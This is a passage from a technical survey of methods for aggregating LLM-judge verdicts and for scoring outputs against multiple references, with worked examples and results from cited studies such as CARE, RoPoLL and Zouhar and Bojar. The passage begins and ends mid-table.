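| Majority | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A simplified version of the Dawid–Skene method works like this:

1. Guess the labels. The majority row is the usual starting point.
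2. Estimate each judge's error rate against that guess. A and B each disagree with it on two outputs, so their estimated accuracy is 80%. C, D and E each disagree on three, which gives 70%.
3. Re-estimate the labels with log-odds weights. An 80% judge has a weight of 1.39 and a 70% judge 0.85. On output 3, A and B together have 2.77 against 2.54 for the other three, so the label changes from 1 to 0. No other label changes.
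4. Repeat. Against the new labels, A and B are 90% accurate and C, D and E only 60%. The weights on output 3 are now 4.39 against 1.22. The labels stay the same, so the procedure stops.

The full method keeps a probability for each label, so a doubtful output counts partly as correct and partly as incorrect. It also gives each judge separate error rates for correct and incorrect outputs, so it can detect a judge that approves nearly everything.

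Like weighting by agreement with the majority, this method depends on judges making independent errors. When two judges make the same mistakes, their agreement inflates the method's estimate of their skill.

Suppose that judges A, B and C are each right on eight outputs out of ten, and no two of them are wrong on the same output. Judges D and E are versions of one model, always give the same verdict, and are right on six. On three of the four outputs that D and E get wrong, one of the other judges is also wrong, so the majority of the five is wrong on those three outputs and right on the other seven.

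| | True accuracy | Agreement with the majority | Agreement after one more round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| D and E | 60% | 90% | 100% |

The two copies now have enough weight to outvote the other three, so the method adopts all their verdicts. It gets six of the ten labels right, one fewer than the simple majority, and rates its two worst judges as perfect. A majority of A, B and C alone would have got all ten right.

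Something similar may happen with real judges. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) combined the scores of 11 to 20 small models on six classification and preference datasets. Dawid–Skene beat majority vote on three datasets, by 3 to 10 points, and lost on the other three. On two sets of paired answers from the PKU safety collection, its accuracy was about 55%, while majority vote reached 70%. For Kohli's nine judges, Dawid–Skene and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap to the simulated independent panel.

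### Modelling which judges agree

If dependence misleads a weighted vote, the rule can include it. Balasubramanian and colleagues borrow the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe how neighbouring magnets align. It gives each judge a tendency to vote 1 and each pair of judges a coupling, which is positive if they tend to vote 1 together and negative if they tend not to. The log-odds that an output is correct are then

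$$c + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i<m} u_{im}\, x_i x_m$$

where $x_i$ is judge *i*'s vote, 1 or 0. An ordinary weighted vote has only the constant and the first sum. The second sum adds or subtracts something whenever two particular judges both vote 1.

Invented numbers show how much this can matter in the three-judge example from Balasubramanian and colleagues, where judges 2 and 3 tend to agree on incorrect outputs and disagree on correct ones.

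| Verdicts of judges 2 and 3 | If the output is correct | If it is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Both "correct" | 20% | 30% |
| One of each | 80% | 0% |
| Both "incorrect" | 0% | 70% |

Judges 2 and 3 are each better than chance, with an accuracy of 60% on correct outputs and 70% on incorrect ones. They both vote "correct" on 20% of correct outputs and 30% of incorrect ones. Judge 1 is right 70% of the time, independently of them. The probability that judge 1 votes "incorrect" and the other two vote "correct" is therefore 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% if the output is correct and 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% if it is incorrect. If both kinds of output are equally common, an output with these votes is 78% likely to be incorrect, although the majority calls it correct. Over all outputs, the majority is right 73% of the time and the best possible rule is right 92.5% of the time.

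A gain this large requires an unusual pattern of agreement. The paper's own numerical example shows a smaller gain. Two of its three judges are usually wrong, and the vote pattern it analyses occurs on about one item in 400. Summed over all eight vote patterns, the example's figures imply an accuracy of 86.2% for the best rule and 83.8% for a weighted vote that assumes independence.

If the couplings are the same for correct and incorrect outputs, the pairwise terms cancel and the rule becomes an ordinary weighted vote again, with weights that account for judges that repeat one another. Both versions estimate their parameters without human labels, using the same alternating procedure as Dawid–Skene. However, the method has more parameters to estimate, since six judges already form 15 pairs.

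The study tested six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic and whether a news summary is accurate.

| Task | Majority | Weighted vote | Ising, same couplings | Ising, separate couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Summaries | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

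These are large gains for a method that uses no labels. In a later version with more judges, the gains over the weighted vote were 6 to 10 points, and on summaries the simpler Ising model did slightly better (80.6% against 80.1%). Both sets of results compare ways of combining votes, so they don't show whether the best single judge would have done as well.

### Separating quality from shared tastes

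Couplings describe pairs of judges, but a preference for long answers can shift a whole panel's scores in the same direction. Zhao and colleagues designed CARE for this case. It treats each judge's score as a mixture of the output's true quality and one or more hidden confounders, such as length or style, that affect several judges but are unrelated to quality.

The method uses the relationships between the judges' scores across all items to compute how closely each pair of judges is linked after allowing for all the others. It then separates the resulting table into a few direct links between particular judges and the broad patterns that hidden factors produce across many judges. Each broad pattern could be the one that reflects quality.

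An evaluator can't tell from the scores alone which candidate factor represents quality. By default, CARE picks the factor that accounts for the most shared variation and weights the judges by how strongly they respond to it. This works if the judges mainly have quality in common, but if they all respond more strongly to length, CARE will measure length. For evaluators who doubt the default, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated items to choose the factor.

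That procedure is CARE-SVD, which suits numerical scores. For yes-or-no labels and preferences, CARE-Tensor sorts the judges into three roughly independent groups and identifies the factors from how all three groups vary together.

CARE-SVD had the lowest error on each of six datasets with numerical ratings. The paper's headline figure, a 26.8% reduction in error on UltraFeedback (a set of rated chatbot answers), is relative to a majority vote, which is a poor way to combine ratings. Compared with a plain average, CARE-SVD reduced error by 9% on UltraFeedback and by 5% to 33% across the six datasets, with a mean of 15%.

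The table gives accuracy on the other six datasets.

| Dataset | Majority | Average | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 55.1% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| Civil Comments | 69.1% | 69.0% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU, better answer | 70.1% | 72.6% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU, safer answer | 69.8% | 71.7% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 63.4% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
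| Summaries | 60.0% | 68.3% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor beat the plain average on all six, by 1 to 13 points. CARE-SVD beat CARE-Tensor on two but fell below majority vote on three, so an evaluator who picks the wrong version can lose accuracy. The comparison does not include the best single judge, as with the Ising results.

The hidden factors can also help to diagnose a panel. On a set of peer reviews from a machine-learning conference, one confounder correlated with review length (0.49). In another test, the judges assessed worthless answers consisting of a stock phrase. The majority accepted "Thought process:" as correct 67% of the time, while CARE-Tensor never did. The majority accepted "Solution" 56% of the time, and CARE-Tensor still accepted it 37% of the time.

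### Limiting the damage from a broken judge

Some judge errors are failures to return a valid score rather than misjudgements of the output. A model may refuse to answer, or return text that the evaluator's program cannot parse and records as a zero. If two judges give an output 3 points and a third score is recorded as zero, the mean falls to 2. If the third score is a garbled 300, the mean rises to 102. The median is 3 in both cases. Adding judges reduces the effect of one bad score on the mean, but a sufficiently extreme score can still move the mean by any amount.

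*RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) applies this idea to judges that score several qualities at once, such as helpfulness and correctness. It treats each judge's scores as a point in space and returns the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' points. The algorithm starts from the mean, then repeatedly takes a weighted average of the points, weighting each judge by one divided by its distance from the current estimate, until the estimate settles.

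If two of three judges are within a distance *r* of the true scores, the geometric median is within 1.15*r*, wherever the third judge is. In general, when a share *α* of the judges is corrupted, the factor is

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\sqrt{1-2\alpha}}$$

It grows without limit as *α* approaches one half. Above one half, no rule that uses only the scores can work, because a corrupted majority can give the same scores as a sound one.

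The same limit applies to honest judges that share a bias. Suppose an output deserves 3 points, one judge gives it 3, and two lenient judges give it 5. The median is 5 and the mean is 4.3, so the median, though robust, is further from the correct score. RoPoLL's theory assumes that working judges are right on average. It includes a version for correlated judges, but that version guarantees nothing at the correlations the team measured, because the guaranteed probability of staying within the bound is below zero for a panel of any size.

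The team used 13 open models on three datasets and inserted failures at random. The most dramatic result is on HelpSteer 2, which is scored from 0 to 4. With 40% of scores corrupted, the typical error was about 4,951 points for the three-judge mean and 9.2 for RoPoLL. Both errors exceed the range of the scale, so neither result is usable. Most of the corrupted scores also fell outside the scale, so a program that rejects impossible values would catch most of them without any new rule.

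Failures within the scale are a fairer test. When 30% of the judges' scores were random minimums and maximums, a panel of small models had a typical error of 1.18 with RoPoLL and about 1.45 with the mean, a reduction of 19%. Without inserted failures, RoPoLL's error was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's, with a median increase of 0.9%. Judges naturally failed to return a readable score an average of 0.6% of the time on HelpSteer 2 and 3.4% on HelpSteer 3, although the smallest model failed on 33% of the latter. RoPoLL therefore protects a panel with an unreliable member while adding little error, but it does little for a panel whose only problem is that its members share opinions.

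### Unanimity and vetoes

The rules so far are meant to find the right verdict. When wrongly accepting an answer is worse than wrongly rejecting one, the evaluator can require more than a majority for acceptance. This is the case, for example, when a program runs whatever code the judges approve.

Suppose three independent judges each accept 90% of correct outputs and 40% of incorrect ones. All three accept a correct output with probability 0.9³ = 72.9% and an incorrect one with probability 0.4³ = 6.4%.

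| Votes needed to accept | Correct outputs accepted | Incorrect outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 99.9% | 78.4% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 35.2% |
| All three | 72.9% | 6.4% |

Among 1,000 outputs of which 800 are correct, the majority wrongly rejects 22 and wrongly accepts 70, while unanimity wrongly rejects 217 and wrongly accepts 13. The majority is much more accurate, with about 92 mistakes against 230. But unanimity makes about 58 fewer wrong acceptances and 194 more wrong rejections, so it is the better rule if a wrong acceptance is more than 3.4 times as bad as a wrong rejection.

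Shared errors weaken this protection. If all three judges accept the same 20% of incorrect outputs, and each independently accepts a quarter of the rest, each still accepts 40% overall. But the share accepted by all three rises to about 21%, more than three times what it was before.

In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) tested unanimity on database queries. They had 15 open models write queries for 82 questions about an online shop, and counted a query as correct if it returned the same results as a human-written one on ten test databases. The six best models then judged all 492 queries the six had written, including their own, in every possible panel of one to six members. The judges saw the question and the structure of the database but no reference query.

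Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but more than 60% of the incorrect ones. The best panels of two or three still accepted nearly all the correct queries and somewhat less than 60% of the incorrect ones. If three judges each accepted 60% of the incorrect queries independently, all three would accept only 22% of them, so these judges probably overlooked many of the same faults. Panels of four or five accepted few incorrect queries but rejected many more correct ones.

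The choice of judges mattered as much as their number. Codegemma 7B was among the best models at writing queries but the worst at judging them, and could hardly tell good queries from bad. The rates for incorrect queries are imprecise because most of the six models answered nearly every question correctly, so there were few incorrect queries to judge. Ullah and Serwadda did not test a majority vote, so their results do not show how much of the benefit came from requiring unanimity.

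The strictest veto rule accepts an output only if every judge accepts it, while a softer one rejects an output when a chosen number of judges object. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested the softer rule with judges that accept too readily. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school pupils, and the same 14 judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. People labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 92.5% of it valid.

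Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Such a judge is still about 90% accurate because invalid feedback is rare. A majority vote rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Letting any four of the 14 judges veto feedback raised this to 30.9%, and the panel still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback was accepted by all 14 judges, so no veto rule could have rejected it.

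### What human labels add

The Singapore team mainly wanted to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. On the six labelled models, the worst single judge's estimate was off by up to 17.6 percentage points, the majority vote's by up to 14.8 and the four-vote veto's by up to 2.8.

AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, the team's summary, uses these figures to argue that majority voting helps only marginally. But almost 10% of the judges' verdicts were missing or unreadable, so the majority rule counted too few votes for "valid". After the team repaired most of these verdicts, the majority rule's largest error fell to 4.8 points. Repairing the data therefore helped more than changing the rule. The team also needed the human labels to find that four was the best number of objections.

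Those labels can do more than set a threshold. Suppose a judge accepts a share $v^+$ of valid outputs and rejects a share $v^-$ of invalid ones. If a share *g* of a model's outputs is valid, the judge accepts

$$P = g\,v^+ + (1-g)(1-v^-)$$

An evaluator who knows the judge's two rates can solve this for *g*. For example, if a judge accepts 96% of valid outputs and 75% of invalid ones, and it approves 94% of a new model's outputs, the corrected estimate is (0.94 − 0.75)/(0.96 − 0.75), or 90.5%. The correction is sensitive to small changes in the approval rate, because a change of one percentage point moves the estimate by almost five.

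Jain and colleagues made the estimates more stable by fitting all the judges and models together. Their regression uses the 196 approval rates of 14 judges on 14 models to estimate 42 unknowns: each model's share of valid feedback and each judge's two rates. Human labels for some of the models constrain the fit. Without labels, the largest error was 15.8 points, worse than that of a repaired majority vote. With one labelled model, the largest error matched that of the best veto, and with five it fell to 1.2 points.

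The paper calls this a twofold improvement over the best 14-model ensemble, but by its own description 1.2 points is an average error over six tests, while the veto's 2.8 points is the worst of six. Each of the six tests calibrates on five of the labelled models and tests on the sixth. Five labelled models amount to about 5,000 labelled pieces of feedback, and the team spent some 200 hours on the labelling. The method also assumes that a judge's two rates are the same for every model it assesses.

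The regression corrects a model's average but doesn't change individual verdicts. In the example above, about 905 of 1,000 outputs are valid. The judge accepts 869 of these along with 71 invalid outputs, and rejects 36 valid and 24 invalid ones. The evaluator can now report a share of valid outputs close to 90.5%, but still doesn't know which 71 of the accepted outputs are bad. Three in five of the rejected outputs are also good. This correction is enough for choosing between two chatbots, but a developer who wants to block bad answers needs either better judges or a stricter rule.

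### When debate beats a vote

The rules above combine fixed verdicts. In a debate, judges can revise their verdicts before they are combined, but published results conflict on whether this helps. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, report that debate is generally more accurate than a majority vote. They ran seven copies of one model, each of which read the others' answers and could revise its own. The debate ended when all seven agreed. If they still disagreed after ten rounds, the majority answer was used.

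The paper also proves that debate beats the initial vote. The proof assumes that at least one copy starts with the right understanding of the task, that the task favours that understanding, that the copies answer independently once their understanding is fixed, and that they then update their beliefs as ideal reasoners would. Under these assumptions, good arguments displace bad ones, which is most of what the proof has to show.

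Debate beat the vote in 15 of 22 combinations of model and dataset, lost in six and tied in one. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest model, gained from debate on all six datasets, by 0.8 to 4.1 points. But many differences were smaller than the reported uncertainty of two to four points. On BIG-Bench's reasoning questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.0% with debate, compared with 81.8% with a vote and 78.7% with a single copy.

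The debates run by Laddha and colleagues, described earlier, always did worse than their best participant, but their conditions differed from those of Hu and colleagues. Laddha's small judges could see the correct answer and were already right on most items alone. Hu and colleagues gave their judges only the task, on which single copies were right between 40% and 83% of the time, so one copy might notice something the others missed. They also compared debate with a vote among equally capable judges, which is easier to beat than the best member of a mixed panel.

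Debate therefore seems most promising for a strong model on hard questions without a reference. Even then, after two rounds of debate on JudgeBench, the seven copies were usually either all right or all wrong, so an evaluator could no longer use split votes to find doubtful items.

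## Scoring against several references: maximum, mean or vote

*Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) uses an example to show why scoring a chatbot against a single reference answer is unfair. Someone calls the emergency services and says, "I would like to report a break-in." "Was anything stolen?" is a good reply, but if the only reference answer is "When was this break-in?", a program that compares the words will give that reply almost no credit.

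Even human-written answers can score low when compared with other human-written answers. *References Matter* (2025) compared each person's summary of a document with other people's summaries of it. The average ROUGE-L scores, which measure the longest series of words that two texts have in common, were only 25 to 29 out of 100 across three datasets.

An evaluator who collects several references to avoid this problem needs a rule for combining the matches.

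### Three rules

Suppose that comparing an output with *n* references gives the matches $m_1, \dots, m_n$, each between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (a perfect match). The maximum rule keeps the best match, and the mean rule averages them all:

$$S_{\max} = \max_i m_i \qquad\qquad S_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i$$

For a vote, the evaluator sets a threshold, say 0.5, and accepts the output if more than half of the matches reach it.

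If an output's match scores against three references are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the maximum is 0.9, the mean is 0.4, and the output loses a majority vote two to one. The maximum rule is right for the emergency call, because a reply only needs to agree with one of the good replies.

A judge model can give one verdict per reference, with each verdict counting as a vote, as in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026). An evaluator can also put all the references into one prompt, as in *MORQA* (2025), a benchmark of medical answers, but the judge then combines them in its own way.

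*A Formal Framework for Fluency-based Multi-Reference Evaluation in Grammatical Error Correction* (Klinger, Huang and colleagues, 2025) works out how an extra reference affects the score under these rules. It can never lower the maximum, but it lowers the mean whenever the new match is below the current mean. In the example, adding a fourth good reference with a match of 0 would reduce the mean from 0.4 to 0.3, even though the output is no worse.

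A weighted mean is a compromise between the maximum and the plain mean. Klinger and colleagues weight each match in proportion to $e^{\tau m_i}$, so a larger *τ* gives better matches more weight. The example scores 0.54 with *τ* = 1 and 0.87 with *τ* = 5.

Another option is to pool the references. BLEU, a widely used metric for translation, counts how many short word sequences in the output appear in any of the references. This can reward an output for joining two halves that don't fit together. For example, with the references "He has lived here for years" and "He moved here years ago", the faulty output "He has lived here years ago" gets 100% on word pairs, because each of its five pairs of neighbouring words appears in one of the references. Scored against each reference separately, its maximum is 60% and its mean is 50%. BLEU also counts longer sequences, which lowers the score for some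 of these faults.

Klinger and colleagues tried the rules on essays in Estonian, Czech and Ukrainian that the model DeepSeek-V3 had corrected. Pooling gave the highest scores on all seven sets of essays, while the mean rule gave lower scores than a single reference on two of them. The study did not compare the scores with human ratings. A rule can raise scores without making them more accurate, so higher scores are not necessarily the improvement that the paper describes.

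### What the maximum rule costs

The maximum rule accepts an answer that matches any one reference, the opposite of requiring judges to be unanimous. Suppose a wrong answer has a 5% chance of falsely matching each reference, independently of the others. With five references, the chance that it matches none is 0.95⁵ ≈ 77%, so the maximum rule accepts it about 23% of the time. With so few references, this is close to the sum of the individual chances (5 × 5% = 25%), as *Multiple-Choice Question Generation* (2022) points out for a similar case.

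Good answers benefit from the same effect. Suppose a good answer matches any one reference 40% of the time, again independently.

| References | Good answers accepted by maximum | Wrong answers accepted by maximum | Good answers accepted by vote | Wrong answers accepted by vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| 3 | 78% | 14% | 35% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 92% | 23% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 9 | 99% | 37% | 27% | under 0.01% |

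The vote rejects most good answers and gets worse as references are added, as would a panel of judges who are each right only 40% of the time. Adding references helps the maximum rule, but only up to a point. If half the outputs are good, its accuracy rises from 67.5% with one reference to 84.8% with five, then falls to 81.0% with nine. If only one output in five is good, two references are best, and five are worse than one.

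An evaluator who adds references can offset the extra wrong acceptances by making the matching stricter. To keep the rate of wrong acceptances at 5% with five references, each reference can falsely match only about 1% of wrong answers. Adding references often raises the rate less than the table suggests, because references tend to resemble one another and falsely match the same outputs.

Oh, Go and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Question Generation Needs More References*, measured how much the maximum rule raises the scores of bad outputs. They used a collection of 3,164 machine-written quiz questions that people had labelled as acceptable or not. Questions with a perfect human score served as references, and ChatGPT wrote 20 paraphrases of each. The table shows how much the average score rose, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the team used the best match among the original reference and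 its paraphrases instead of the original alone.

| Metric | Accepted questions | Rejected questions |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | +0.227 | +0.035 |
| ROUGE-L | +0.122 | +0.085 |
| METEOR | +0.103 | +0.094 |
| BERTScore | +0.059 | +0.040 |
| MoverScore | +0.044 | +0.019 |
| BLEURT | +0.040 | +0.037 |

The paper argues that the rule is safe because bad questions gain less than good ones. This is clearly true for BLEU-4, which needs exact sequences of four words. But with METEOR, which also accepts synonyms, and BLEURT, a model trained on human ratings, bad questions gained more than 90% as much as good ones. A nearly equal rise does little harm when the evaluator only ranks outputs, but it lets more bad outputs reach a fixed pass mark.

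### Wrong references and paraphrases

Suppose three references for the year the Berlin Wall fell are 1989, 1989 and 1991. An output of "1991", which matches only the wrong reference, scores 1 under the maximum rule, 1/3 under the mean and 0 under the vote. An output of "1989" scores 1, 2/3 and 1. Under the maximum rule, then, a wrong reference never lowers the score of a correct answer, but every output that repeats the mistake gets full marks. The mean and the vote give some protection against this, as long as most of the references are right.

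The wrong answer "1991" and the good reply "Was anything stolen?" can get the same scores against their three references, one high and two low. No rule that uses only those scores can then accept the good reply and reject the wrong answer. The evaluator also has to know whether the references are alternatives or should all agree.

Krumdick and colleagues checked GPT-4's answers and found 15 in 40 faulty. If three references were each faulty that often, and independently, at least one would be faulty on 76% of questions and at least two on 32%. References from the same model would probably be wrong on the same hard questions, which would make a vote less useful.

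Paraphrased references help match outputs that express the same answer in other words, but they do not add other answers. If all three references ask when the break-in happened, "Was anything stolen?" might match them at 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and it would fail under every rule. Paraphrases also repeat any mistake in the original, so an output with the wrong year would match all three paraphrases of "The Wall fell in 1991".

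### Dialogue and quiz questions

Most of the evidence on how many references to use predates judge models and comes from text metrics, programs that score how similar an output is to a reference. Researchers test a metric by measuring how well its scores correlate with human ratings of the same outputs.

Gupta and colleagues took 6,740 points in everyday conversations and paid online workers to write four more replies for each. For 100 of these points, people gave ratings from 1 to 5 to replies from four chatbots and a person. All 11 metrics matched these ratings better when each reply was scored against five references, keeping the highest score, than when it was scored against one. The rank correlation rose from 0.03 to 0.21 for BLEU on word pairs and from 0.11 to 0.22 for METEOR. Agreement improved quickly up to three to five references, then more slowly, and stopped improving at about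 eight.

Those correlations are still weak, but adding references did correct one odd result. BLEU had scored human replies below those of three of the four chatbots, but with several references it scored the human replies highest by a wide margin. On two metrics that compare numerical representations of words, one chatbot still scored slightly higher than people. Gupta and colleagues note that extra references also raise the scores of dull replies such as "I don't know".

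Extra references help less if a metric is unsuited to the task. *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues, 2020) tested how well metrics separate five good replies from five replies taken from other conversations. METEOR's accuracy was 59.8% with one reference, 68.5% with the mean score over four references and 68.0% with the maximum. The mean and the maximum were about equally good for most metrics, probably because a reply from another conversation matches none of the references. No metric of this kind got above 70.4%, while a trained model that used the conversation and no references reached 88.3%.

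For quiz questions, Oh and colleagues found that adding paraphrases stopped helping after about five. With all 20, the correlation between BLEU-4 and the human scores rose from 0.20 to 0.36. The correlation for BLEURT, which already accounts for many paraphrases, rose only from 0.47 to 0.50.

The quality of the paraphrases also mattered. Annotators checked 50 paraphrases from each language model and found that 93% of ChatGPT's kept the original meaning, compared with 79% of GPT-3's when it was given no examples. At those rates, a set of 20 would contain one or two bad paraphrases from ChatGPT and about four from GPT-3, and under the maximum rule a single bad paraphrase can let a bad question through. With GPT-3's paraphrases, BLEURT's correlation was slightly lower than with the single original. An older paraphrasing program lowered it to 0.43.

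Scores can also level off as references are added because few test items have many references. When Klinger and colleagues tested up to seven references on 1,137 Chinese sentences, the scores stabilised after three or four. But only 75 of the sentences had four or more references, so adding more could do little to change the average.

### Translation: more references or a better one

Zouhar and Bojar (2024), in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, compared the rules on translations from English into Czech. They had four human translations of each sentence, from agencies of different quality and from translation scholars, and tested how well six metrics agreed with people about which machine translation was better. The table gives this agreement as Kendall's tau. Its single reference is the translation that worked best on average, which came from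 a high-quality agency.

| Metric | Single reference | Mean of four | Maximum of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.137 |
| chrF | 0.128 | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| TER | 0.114 | 0.124 | 0.134 |
| COMET (2020) | 0.185 | 0.189 | 0.182 |
| COMET (2022) | 0.191 | 0.199 | 0.192 |
| BLEURT | 0.199 | 0.202 | 0.197 |
| Average | 0.154 | 0.166 | 0.165 |

For BLEU, chrF and TER, which compare strings of characters or words, the maximum was as good as the mean or slightly better. For COMET and BLEURT, which are models trained on human ratings, the mean was better. For each of the three trained metrics, the maximum over four references was slightly worse than the best single reference for that metric. A likely reason is that trained metrics already recognise different wordings, so a close match matters less, and the maximum picks out whichever score happens to be too high.

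Zouhar and Bojar drew references at random from a larger pool that included edited versions and averaged the scores across them. Most of the benefit came with at least three references per sentence, and references beyond the seventh added almost nothing.

*Towards Multiple References Era* (2023) reports the opposite for trained metrics: taking the maximum helped, while averaging hurt. Its extra references came from language models, whereas those in the Czech study came from people. Any poor generated references would have lowered the mean scores of good outputs, which may explain the difference.

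A better reference can help more than several extra ones. In the Czech study, replacing the worst translation with the best reference raised the average tau from 0.129 to 0.154, twice the gain from then adding the other three. Having a professional edit the worst translation also raised it to 0.154. The scholars' version, the most careful translation, scored only 0.147, probably because they had restructured sentences so freely that good machine translations no longer resembled theirs. These figures come from a small set of news sentences in one language pair.

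Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, found little value in pooling references. They ranked 22 systems that translated 1,997 sentences from English into German. They commissioned a second reference translation and asked linguists to paraphrase both it and the original reference as much as possible. The table shows how closely BLEU's ranking matched the human ranking.

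| References | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Original translation | 0.72 |
| Second translation | 0.76 |
| Both translations, pooled | 0.75 |
| The better-rated translation of each sentence | 0.78 |
| Paraphrase of the original | 0.79 |
| Both paraphrases, pooled | 0.79 |
| All four, pooled | 0.75 |

One good paraphrase did as well as any combination and better than pooling all four references. Freitag and colleagues explain that human translators tend to follow the word order of the source text, so ordinary translations share a style, and pooling two of them favors systems with that style even more. Many of the matches with ordinary translations were stock phrases such as "he said". The paraphrases had fewer matches, but those matches more often involved content, such as names. Adding paraphrases to the pool changed little because the ordinary translations had already matched most of the same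 phrases.

Facebook's system, which people rated highest, ranked only sixth of the top seven by BLEU with the original reference, scoring 43.6. With the paraphrased reference, its score dropped to 15.1, but it ranked first. People had rated the paraphrases as slightly less accurate translations than the originals, so a reference that avoided the translators' common style was more useful for these metrics than one with the highest rating.

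### Summaries

With the maximum rule, using four references instead of fewer made no substantial difference to how well metrics agreed with human ratings on *SQuALITY* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2022), a collection of questions about science-fiction stories. Four writers answered each question with a summary of about 240 words. People rated two models' summaries and one human summary for each of 100 questions.

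Wang and colleagues explain that each summary matched all four references about equally well. The better model's score on ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, was 41.5 out of 100 against the best-matching reference and 37.9 on average across all four. The references differed quite a lot, with pairs sharing only a third of their words. But long texts on the same story share many common words whatever points they make, so counting shared words hardly shows which reference an output resembles. Among the models' summaries alone, the metrics' correlations with human ratings were between −0.11 and 0.06, so they were almost no help in judging which model's summary was better, however many references were used.

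*References Matter* found both results. On SummEval, a set of news articles, agreement with human ratings of individual summaries rose steadily with more references. On GUMSum, which covers 12 kinds of text, extra references had no effect on agreement or reduced it slightly.

| | SummEval | GUMSum |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 100 | 48 |
| References per document | 11 | 5 |
| Similarity of the references | Low | Higher, because writers had strict guidelines |
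| Rated systems | 16 from before large language models | 4 large language models |

One plausible explanation is that the references are similar, so a fifth summary written to the same guidelines adds little. Another is that the outputs were all good, which generally makes metrics agree less with people. The four models' average ratings on GUMSum were between 4.1 and 4.8 out of 5, and they were within half a point of each other on every criterion. The two datasets differ in too many ways for the study to separate these causes. The study nevertheless concludes that more references "consistently" improve agreement with people, which the GUMSum results contradict.

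The study also tested how much a ranking depends on the choice of references. It drew one reference per article at random, ranked 20 systems, and repeated this 100 times. On SummEval, the average tau between two such rankings was 0.38 for BLEU, 0.63 for ROUGE-L and 0.86 for BLEURT. Two evaluators using BLEU with different but equally good references could therefore rank many of the systems differently. Rankings became more stable with more references, and more so with the mean of ROUGE than with its maximum. The maximum depends on one reference per article, so it can change suddenly when the set of references changes.

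### Which rule fits which references

The maximum rule is right when the references are alternative, complete answers, as with replies to a caller. *LLM-Based Multi-Reference Evaluation for Efficient and Robust Assessment of Phrase Break Annotations* (2026) covers another such case, the places where a speaker may pause in a sentence. Scoring against a single reference pattern of pauses rejected too many acceptable patterns. With several reference patterns, the average gap between the metric's acceptance rate and people's fell to about 7%. The number of references can vary with the question. Gupta and colleagues point out that "Would you like to dance?" has fewer possible replies than "What did you do yesterday?"

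The mean rule suits references that each give a partial view of one answer. Suppose three people summarise a long report and each picks out different points. One output makes the same choice as the first person and scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 against the three summaries. Another covers the main points of all three and scores 0.6 against each. The broad output wins under the mean rule, by 0.6 to 0.37, although it would lose under the maximum rule, by 0.6 to 0.9. Even an excellent output cannot match every partial reference perfectly, so the mean is useful for comparing outputs on the same document but not as a mark out of 1.

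If the references are noisy copies of one answer, such as paraphrases or several people's attempts at the same fact, their match scores are repeated measurements of the same thing. Suppose there are five scores with independent, normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 0.10. The mean is unbiased and has a standard deviation of 0.045, while the maximum is 0.12 too high on average and has a standard deviation of 0.067. A vote is safer than the mean if some copies may be completely wrong, because each bad copy gets only one vote, however extreme its score.

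Real sets of references often contain more than one good answer. Two people might give one answer and three people another. An output that scores 0.9 and 0.8 against the first answer's references and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 against the second's has a mean of only 0.42. The evaluator can instead group the references by answer, average the scores within each group and keep the highest average, which here is 0.85. This reduces the influence of a bad reference, and the output doesn't lose points for differing from the other answer. A group with a single reference is less reliable, because that reference could be a rare good answer or a mistake. A person should check it before the evaluator uses it for scoring.

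## One good reference, several references or more judges

If every judge lacks a fact, a vote among them cannot supply it, however many judges there are. One good reference answer can give all of them the fact and so correct mistakes that extra judges would only repeat.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

Krumdick and colleagues had financial professionals write 160 questions with worked answers. One question concerns a two-year telephone lease that starts in April 2023, with $3,000 due at once and $9,000 at the end of each year. The reference answer spreads the $21,000 evenly over the two years, so the expense for the nine months to December is $7,875. A judge model that doesn't apply this rule might accept an answer of $3,000, the amount paid so far. Two more judges that don't apply it would probably accept the same wrong answer.

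The experts also graded the judge models' own answers, showing which questions each judge could answer itself. The table gives each judge's agreement with the experts (kappa) when picking the correct one of two responses. The judge had no reference, its own answer as the reference, or a human-written reference.

| Judge | Could it answer the question? | No reference | Own answer | Human reference |
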